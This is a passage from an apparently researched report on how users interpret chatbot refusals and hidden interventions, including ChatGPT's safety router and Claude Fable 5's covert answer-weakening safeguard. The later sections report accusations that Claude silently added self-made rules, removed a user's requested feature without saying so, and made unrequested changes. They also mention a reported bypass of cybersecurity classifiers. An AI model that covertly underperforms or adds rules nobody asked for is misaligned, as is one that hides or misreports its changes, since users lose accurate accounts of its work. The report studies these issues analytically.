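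Researchers then need to ask users what they concluded. They could take replies from an audit and show some participants three answers, and others a refusal followed by two answers. Both groups would estimate how likely the chatbot is to answer the same request next time, and say whether a refusal would reflect a rule or a lack of ability. If the audit had found a 30% refusal rate, the correct estimate would be 70% for both groups. If the first group averaged 95% and the second 45%, that would show that chance alone had pushed their expectations in opposite directions.

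Whether people trust a chatbot's answers too much or too little depends on both what they expect the chatbot to do and how accurate its answers are. Refusal audits rarely record accuracy. Claims about reliance also require a record of what people do with the answers.

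## What users say in interviews and online communities

Interviews and forum posts are the most direct record of what users conclude from a refusal, because people explain in their own words why they think a chatbot declined. These accounts don't reliably show how many users think the same way, since people with strong feelings are more likely to volunteer or post. Researchers can also rarely check whether users' explanations are right.

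### Refusals in conversations about mental health

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. They surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had encountered refusals while seeking support. In the interviews, the professionals commented on refusals that survey participants had described.

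Users had formed expectations long before any refusal. One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to AI characters, heard friends praise ChatGPT, and come to think of it as a friend. He was angry when it declined a subject, because he thought a friend should talk about anything. Another user reasoned that if Google knows a lot, AI should know everything about mental health. The same refusal could disappoint these users for different reasons, since the first expected the chatbot to be willing to discuss any subject and the second expected it to know the answer.

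When refused, users often felt the system had misread them. One man remarked that a single drink now made him more tired than several had in his youth. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, although he had only been chatting about getting older. He felt the system was no longer on his side and began to wonder what "they" would do with his information. The refusal had lowered his trust in the service's privacy, and a question about the accuracy of its answers would not have revealed this.

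Two women had learned to distinguish kinds of refusal. One said that blunt refusals sounded "corporate" and clearly different from the main system, which could well be correct if a filter had produced them. The other had felt ashamed at first when she received blunt refusals, but came to prefer them to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflage". With a blunt refusal, she at least knew that something she had said had triggered the system. Wester, Zheng and their colleagues found instead that people liked redirection better than a plain no. Their participants rated single replies, whereas she had used chatbots long enough to recognise the stock language.

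Users also wanted refusals that did not blame them. The same woman praised the companion app Replika for saying "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This wording is kinder than an accusation, but if the app refused because of a rule, the wording presents a policy refusal as an inability refusal. A user who believed it might try again in a month, expecting the app to have learned.

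Some users later accepted what had happened. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help, and he could follow the advice because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user concluded that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help him. A third moved to Gemini, which gave her some guidance, though not in as much depth as she wanted. She evidently thought that the limit was specific to ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these users trusted ChatGPT's other answers less.

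The professionals thought that chatbots had no way to repair the relationship after a refusal. One said that when she has to report a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and says they will tell her nothing more, but she can usually work to rebuild their trust. Others wanted chatbots to ask questions before deciding, as a clinician would, such as what the person was really looking for, or whether someone with suicidal thoughts had a plan and the means to carry it out. They also wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the start, as therapists do when they tell new patients what they are obliged to report. Of these proposals, early disclosure would help calibration most, because users would already know about a rule when they ran into it.

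The professionals still generally supported sending people to human help. They accepted that a crisis-line number on its own can feel as if the AI is "hanging up", and one warned that a depressed person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. In the survey, professionals rated example refusals 4.07 on average and users rated them 3.64, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). With so small a sample, the difference could easily be due to chance. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented.

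### Companions that seem to change

Users of companion apps talk to the same character every day, so they notice small changes in its behaviour. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to August 2025 in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationships with an AI. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers read samples before naming the groups. About 26% of posts were about platform governance, such as filters and rules on erotic role-play, and 31% were about technical issues, including changes in behaviour after updates. The odds that a post was about governance rose by 36% a year.

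Many of these users tried to work out a rule they couldn't see. One asked whether the filter had been "reinforced" that month, because they had recently had sex with their AI partner but could no longer kiss it on the neck. Others blamed a model update or stricter censorship for shorter and shallower replies. Some took the new restraint as a change in their partner's personality, and a few believed human moderators were influencing the replies in real time.

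These explanations have different consequences for trust. A filter would affect only certain subjects, an update could have changed everything the companion does, and a human moderator would mean that a stranger is reading the conversation. Some users who couldn't understand the rules or reach anyone at the company gave up on an app. They usually kept using AI companions, and few thought secrecy alone was a reason to leave.

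Chang and colleagues did not check users' claims that a filter or model had changed. Their sample is also narrow, since 94% of the posts came from five communities, all devoted to Replika or Character.AI. Because 91% of the people who posted did so only once, the growth in complaints about governance may reflect new people and new apps more than changes in individual users' views.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, protesters using the hashtag #keep4o said that newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this popular claim by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two later models, and having an AI judge score the replies out of 10. Average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83. Scores for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while scores for avoiding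 harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had noticed a change in safety behaviour and mistaken it for lost empathy. That is plausible, but they tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, through the programming interface rather than the full ChatGPT service that people were complaining about. The AI judge may also have missed what users meant by empathy. Protesters also had different theories about what had changed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that 7.9% of 57,419 interpretable #keep4o posts were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to the model's configuration.

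### Trust after false answers

False answers are a useful comparison because, like refusals, they reveal a chatbot's limits. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, mostly open-ended questions. Of those who used chatbots, 49% said that false answers had not changed their trust, 20% said they trusted chatbots slightly less and 31% much less. The researchers see this as evidence that people adjust their trust to the situation instead of losing it altogether.

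The answers support a weaker conclusion. One participant trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Lower stakes don't make an answer more reliable, but they reduce how sure a person needs to be before using it. The remark therefore describes sensible reliance and reveals little about whether the trust is accurate. Ryser and colleagues had no record of how often ChatGPT was right for each person. Some participants also contradicted themselves, saying they always checked its output while accepting its summaries unchecked.

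The survey itself lowered some people's trust. Two participants apparently learned about false answers from the example in the questionnaire, and one of them then wondered about giving up ChatGPT entirely. Another had gone back to searching Google. Ryser and colleagues describe a small group who avoided chatbots altogether or for certain subjects. They see this withdrawal as a limit of the theory of calibrated trust, which predicts that people will adjust their trust.

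There is little evidence, however, that false answers make people stop using chatbots entirely. The five participants who didn't use chatbots had never used one, and their reasons included mistrust, lack of awareness and a wish to think for themselves. Still, anyone who does stop may never find out what the chatbot can do, like the student in Ojewale and colleagues' study who kept to simple tasks. Refusals might have the same effect, but these percentages can't be applied to them. Unlike someone who catches a false answer, someone who gets an unexplained refusal doesn't know whether the chatbot would have been wrong.

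### How folk theories form when rules are hidden

Folk theories are the explanations users build and share for hidden processes. Much of the research on them comes from social media, where software selects which posts people see. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users, 62.5% of whom did not know that an algorithm filtered their news feed. When the algorithm hid friends' posts, users often thought the friends had chosen to exclude them. Learning about the algorithm made people use Facebook more actively and feel more in control, and two to six months later most were as satisfied as before.

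Once people know that hidden rules exist, they start to guess at them. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and others interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their feeds, and recorded ten folk theories about how the filtering worked. Some users had an interface with "seams", or visible hints about what the algorithm was doing. These hints helped them form theories, though not necessarily correct ones.

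Users' theories about how moderation works also affect how they feel about a company. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 social media users who had experienced moderation, asking how they thought it worked and what they had done to seek redress. She argues that moderation should educate users instead of punishing them. Researchers at the University of Michigan found users testing one another's suspicions of shadowbanning and reporting the results, a practice the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation".

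Facebook users blamed their friends for the algorithm's choices, and chatbot users probably also tend to blame whoever is visible. In a conversation with a chatbot, only the chatbot and the user are visible, which may be why some users of companion chatbots mistook a filter for a change of personality. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that participants explained the same behaviour in very different ways, and that their explanations affected whether they held the model, its designers or themselves responsible. Some attributed a mind to the model even though they knew it worked by statistics.

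A refusal shows users that the system has intervened, though a stock phrase gives them little information about why. When the intervention is hidden, users see no sign of it, like the Facebook users who had never heard of the algorithm that shaped their feeds.

Joint investigation should work less well for chatbots, because their replies vary by chance and between model versions. In the monitoring by Dai and colleagues, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Advice to shorten a request would therefore have made sense for GPT-4.1 users but would mostly not have helped GPT-5 users.

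### Law, company policy, politics or inability

There is little survey evidence on why people think chatbots refuse requests. Zheng and colleagues asked participants which requests a chatbot should refuse, such as those about dangerous topics or private information. The answers show which rules people approve of, but not whether they recognise when a chatbot is applying one. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China, who rated statements such as whether DeepSeek is reliable and good at complex tasks. Users could agree with all of these statements and still suspect political censorship.

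The possible causes also overlap. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to restrict political content, and regulators check that they do. A Chinese chatbot's refusal can therefore result from law, company policy and politics at once. A good survey would let people choose several causes and ask about refusals whose causes the researchers know, so that they could score the answers.

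The nearest evidence comes from 20 interviews that Qu and Wang conducted in Shanghai in early 2025 for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* Seventeen of the interviewees preferred Chinese chatbots, often because their data would stay in the country. But a lawyer said that domestic AI seemed to have a political filter. It gave him template answers when he asked about the Chinese government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms and so seemed more trustworthy. A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep her data in China, but took complaints about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out about them.

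These users distinguished quite carefully between kinds of trust. The lawyer's inference from candour to trustworthiness is weaker, because a model can be frank and wrong. Qu and Wang point out that an answer may feel more real only because it matches the user's own idea of frankness. The interviews also covered evasive answers more than outright refusals.

Good evidence supports the suspicion of a filter, at least on political subjects. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the other five refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that regulation is part of the cause, though the comparison can't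 prove it.

The wording of a refusal can hide its cause. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app would begin to describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete the text and reply, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Users who saw the deleted text knew that the model could produce an answer and that something had stopped it, but those who saw only the final message could take it for a lack of knowledge.

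Users are even less likely to suspect a political reason when their question seems harmless. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall and got a refusal, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. In another case, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Readers who had never heard of Liu would not notice the error, and those who had might take it for an ordinary mistake.

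## Cases in which hidden interventions became public

Users who suspect a hidden intervention can rarely find out whether they are right, but in two cases the company confirmed it. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2025 that ChatGPT was passing some messages to a different model, and Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 model would sometimes give deliberately weakened answers.

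### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers complained that the service was switching their conversations from the model they had chosen to another. The Decoder reported that one user had documented the switch and that others had got similar results. Users identified a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" and what appeared to be a second one for prompts that might involve something illegal. ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models.

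Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, then confirmed the routing in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI had started testing a system that could switch models mid-chat when sensitive or emotional topics came up. The system routed each message separately, and the switch was temporary. Turley added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

Disclosure on request helps only users who already suspect a switch, and it may not help them much. The router chooses a model for each message separately, so the model that answers "Which model are you?" may not be the one that wrote the suspicious reply. The Decoder describes tests in which a user called Lex found that questions about the model's own persona or awareness also triggered the switch, so asking which model was active might itself have caused a switch.

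Lex also found that ChatGPT often rerouted harmless emotional or personal messages. Earlier that month, OpenAI had presented such routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Readers of that announcement would not have expected a stricter model to answer a fond message about a childhood pet. One user's tests can't show how common this was, but Turley's own description also covered far more than acute distress.

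Many of the complaints came from people who paid for a choice of models. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater", and notes that users could not turn the routing off. Part of this anger is about control, which a notice would not have restored. But the missing notice also affects calibration, because someone who picks GPT-4o and unknowingly gets a reply from a stricter model will count that reply as evidence about GPT-4o.

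OpenAI later ended the routing for most users, for other reasons. About four months after launching GPT-5, it removed ChatGPT's model router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan, according to The Decoder. The router had chosen between fast models and slower reasoning models, and had sent messages that showed signs of distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI cited feedback that these users preferred the standard chat, while an unnamed source said slow replies had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI also said the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. Free users who had learned in October that emotional messages went to a stricter model were therefore wrong by the new year, although this was still true for Plus subscribers.

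### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with more safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. In its launch post, Anthropic said that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer these requests instead and that users would always be told when this happened. This visible fallback was deliberately broad and covered most questions about biology and chemistry.

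Anthropic described another safeguard in the model's 319-page system card but did not mention it in the launch post. It applied to requests for help with work on frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for large training runs. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's original statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The listed methods were changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" that shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

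Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A few customers could therefore have encountered it often, despite the small overall share. If the affected organisations had sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their requests would have been affected, compared with 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests.

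Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics felt a tool should either do what it was asked or tell the user that it wouldn't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could go on using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Some prominent users gave the restriction little attention. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote mainly about how well the model performed.

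Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called Fable 5 the smartest model available to the public, but wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust "the best AI model in the world" in his own professional field. His loss of trust had high functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense, because it applied to the subject that the safeguard covered. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to openly pass AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for biology.

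The next day, Anthropic announced that it would do that. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company argued its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing systems, and said it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with American AI chips and software.

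Under the new arrangement described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, the web, desktop and mobile apps send flagged requests to the latest Opus model and show users which model handled them. The API blocks flagged requests and returns a reason category, and developers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

A visible fallback also lets people measure how much a safeguard lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%. Mythos 5, tested without the safeguards, scored 88%. If a hidden safeguard had produced the same gap, outside testers would have seen a lower score without knowing which trials it had affected or whether Fable 5 was a weaker model.

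### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

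Suppose someone probes a classifier by rewording a forbidden request, and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting past it. If the system announces every block, the person can stop at the first version that works, and has a 92% chance of finding one within 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). To reduce that chance to 10%, the developer would have to cut the classifier's miss rate from 5% to about 0.2%. One way is to block more requests that only resemble forbidden ones, but more harmless requests would then get fallbacks. If the safeguard is hidden, the same person gets 50 plausible answers and has to work out which of them, if any, the safeguard didn't weaken.

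That may have been less of an obstacle in the field Anthropic wanted to protect, because AI developers routinely measure their results. Someone who asks for faster code for an AI chip can run each version and time it. Hidden weakening may also leave traces. The revised system card says that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, though it does not report any in the released version.

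Events soon after the launch gave some support to the view that visible safeguards have to be broad. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In it, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It is unclear whether the visible notices helped the Amazon researchers.

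Interventions can also become less frequent as classifiers improve. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that an update Anthropic released in September 2026 reduced interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%, and cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users. By then, the broad safeguards had driven some people away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Visible fallbacks therefore also reduce reliance, but they let users see which tasks to take elsewhere.

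Critics of the hidden version thought Anthropic had counted the wrong errors. A false positive rate counts the harmless requests that the safeguard weakens, but not the users who get unaltered answers and now have to wonder about them. This is the attribution problem again, because any poor answer about machine learning now has one more possible cause. For example, if the safeguard weakened 3 requests in 10,000 but another 300 users in 10,000 started double-checking good answers, most of the harm would fall on people whose answers the safeguard never changed.

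Anthropic conceded in its statement that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." It did not withdraw the claim that visible safeguards catch more harmless requests, and it warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting this kind of research altogether. Notifying users does not address his objection, which is to what Anthropic withholds.

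### What the developers' own rules promise

Anthropic's constitution lets Claude keep its reasons for declining private, but does not let it present a deliberately poorer answer as its best. The first version of the Fable 5 safeguard could give users such an answer. Users get the same poor answer, and the same false impression of what the system can do, whether Claude holds back by choice or is weakened from outside. One could still argue that the rule covers only Claude's own choices, and that in the second case the model is doing its best.

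Anthropic had at least published the policy, so users could know that the safeguard existed. But few customers read a 319-page document, and one who had read it would still have been unable to identify a weakened answer. The system card also reports that Mythos 5 raised a similar objection in tests of how it views its constitution. The model argued that being open at the level of the whole system is different from being honest with the person using it, because few people know the rules that Anthropic publishes.

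The replacement fits the constitution much better. In the programming interface, it does more than the constitution requires, since developers get both a notice that Fable 5 has not answered and the category of reason.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge by the company's own rules. Turley said routing was meant to deliver answers in line with the Model Spec. Under the Model Spec, the system can refuse without giving a reason in some cases, but the user can still see that it has refused. With routing, the stricter model could follow the Model Spec's guidance on responding to grief or anger, and the user could still be wrong about which model had answered.

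Rules about a model's replies do not cover interventions by the system around the model. Developers could add a separate rule requiring products to show a notice beside any reply that another model wrote or that a safeguard weakened.

### Accusations of sabotage in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, more than five months after Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. He had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that passed Claude's work to models from OpenAI and Google. The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

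Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models. One was developed with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps, and the other was developed with Google's Gemini Neon and trained for only 4,000. Astropulse then had Gemini Neon audit other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes reportedly made the software run 1.6 times faster.

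Either sabotage or ordinary bad code could explain these results. The developer made only one attempt with each assistant, and a second attempt often goes better because the developer has learned from the first. A fresh reviewer can also find something to speed up in almost any program. A fairer test would repeat both builds several times and have Claude audit the code written with Gemini, without telling either auditor which assistant had written the code.

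The most specific complaint came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper and wanted it to filter people by race and estimated IQ. Kozloski wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately spoiled the IQ model. If *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) accurately describes the record Kozloski posted, Claude seemed to agree to add the racial policy, then removed it under a rule it had made for itself, without reporting the removal. For the user, that would be a hidden intervention even if nobody at Anthropic had planned it.

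Anthropic denied the accusations. Its spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" and that the company does not weaken answers about AI research while serving them. He thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it makes for itself during long tasks, and suggested asking Claude to review and remove such rules. MadRobot notes that he also acknowledged the hidden limits in June and called them a mistake.

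Arbus confirmed one remaining limit. Anthropic had held back some AI research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2, the model then in use, and had announced this at launch. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the announcement. In areas such as improving language model architectures and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. Anthropic said it had left related skills intact, including ordinary machine-learning research, and did not alter them when serving the model. A small set of topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, still triggered a visible fallback to Opus 5.

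A disclosed limit set in training is easier for users to learn than the June safeguard was. Fable 5.2 should be about equally weak at writing kernels from one day to the next, so a developer who has seen it struggle can reasonably expect it to struggle again. But its answers don't include a notice about the limit, so a developer who missed the announcement might easily mistake a general weakness for interference with one project.

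### Rival explanations and a model's apology

Breunig considered the claim of active sabotage unsubstantiated because the accusers had published screenshots and stories but no full records or experiments that others could repeat. Fable 5.2 did perform worse than GLM-5.3, a competing model, on a benchmark of AI development, but the disclosed training limits could explain that result without secret interference.

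Another explanation, from Breunig, is that developers train models to be proactive because users get annoyed when an assistant keeps stopping to ask questions. The model therefore makes many choices on its own and produces more work than anyone can review. Users who later discover a choice they dislike may see it as incompetence or sabotage. In Breunig's experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without saying so. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. GPT and GLM models had caused similar trouble, as had models with their safety restrictions removed, so a secret Anthropic policy is a less likely explanation for this kind of failure.

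| Possible cause of poor work | What is known | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weakening of live answers | Anthropic did this in June and denies doing it now | The public service does worse than the same model without safeguards |
| Limits set in training | Anthropic disclosed them for Fable 5.2 | Weak results on kernels and architectures, but normal results on other research |
| Overcaution | Anthropic says some reports look like this | Claude's notes contain rules it made up, and removing them helps |
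| Unrequested changes | Breunig saw them with several companies' models | Other models make similar changes, and stricter instructions help |

More than one cause may apply to the same project. Users can test the last three themselves, but properly testing the first would require access to the unrestricted model, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what Anthropic tells them. They have reason to doubt it, since Anthropic chose to hide the June safeguard from the people affected. They also have reason to trust it, since the safeguard became public only because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

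Some users asked Claude instead. Schirano reported that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" but give no explanation. Breunig thinks such confessions prove nothing, because a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for good work. If a model apologises 95% of the time when it has sabotaged the work and 90% of the time when it hasn't, an apology should raise a user's estimate of the chance of sabotage from 20% to only 21%. An explanation would not be conclusive either, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

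Asking a model why it did something can still be useful if the reply points to something the user can check. Breunig credits the developer Jesse Vincent with this habit, which often brings up a detail from hundreds of lines earlier. A user who finds that detail in the record has learned something even if the model's account of its motives is false.

### Suspicion after the safeguard was gone

The June policy was still affecting what people believed in November. Arbus complained that screenshots of an outdated Fable 5 system card were circulating, and Breunig attributes AI developers' lack of trust in Anthropic largely to its decision to hide the safeguard. Anthropic had changed the system within days, but its announcement gave users no way to confirm that nothing similar had replaced it.

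The events of June cannot fully explain developers' reactions, however. Fable 5.2 was limited in some areas, so some developers were probably reacting to a real weakness. Distrust had also begun earlier. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic attributed the tool's month-long decline to engineering missteps (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Being right about the decline would encourage users to trust their own impressions the next time, even though they could notice a decline without knowing its cause.

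The loudest critics were unusual users, including people who build AI models for a living, the group the June safeguard targeted. Most people never ask Claude to design a training pipeline and may not have heard of the dispute. The 3 million views of Schirano's post include readers who disagreed as well as those who were convinced. The ChatGPT complaints came from a wider public, but still from people who cared enough about one model to notice its absence.

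No one measured whether any of these users trusted the systems too much or too little. A developer who stopped using Fable 5 to design chips in June may have been well calibrated, while one who also stopped using it for websites probably overreacted. A list of angry posts would not distinguish between them, and it would omit users who read about the safeguard but kept accepting every answer about chip design.

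Anthropic's usage records could provide more evidence, though those from the days after the disclosure would be of little use. Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of the export controls and restored it on 1 July, so a fall in use during that period isn't evidence of lost trust. A better analysis would start in July and compare customers who develop AI models with similar customers who don't. If the model developers returned for everything except model-building, they lost trust only in the area the safeguard covered, but if they also stayed away for unrelated work, their loss of trust was broader.
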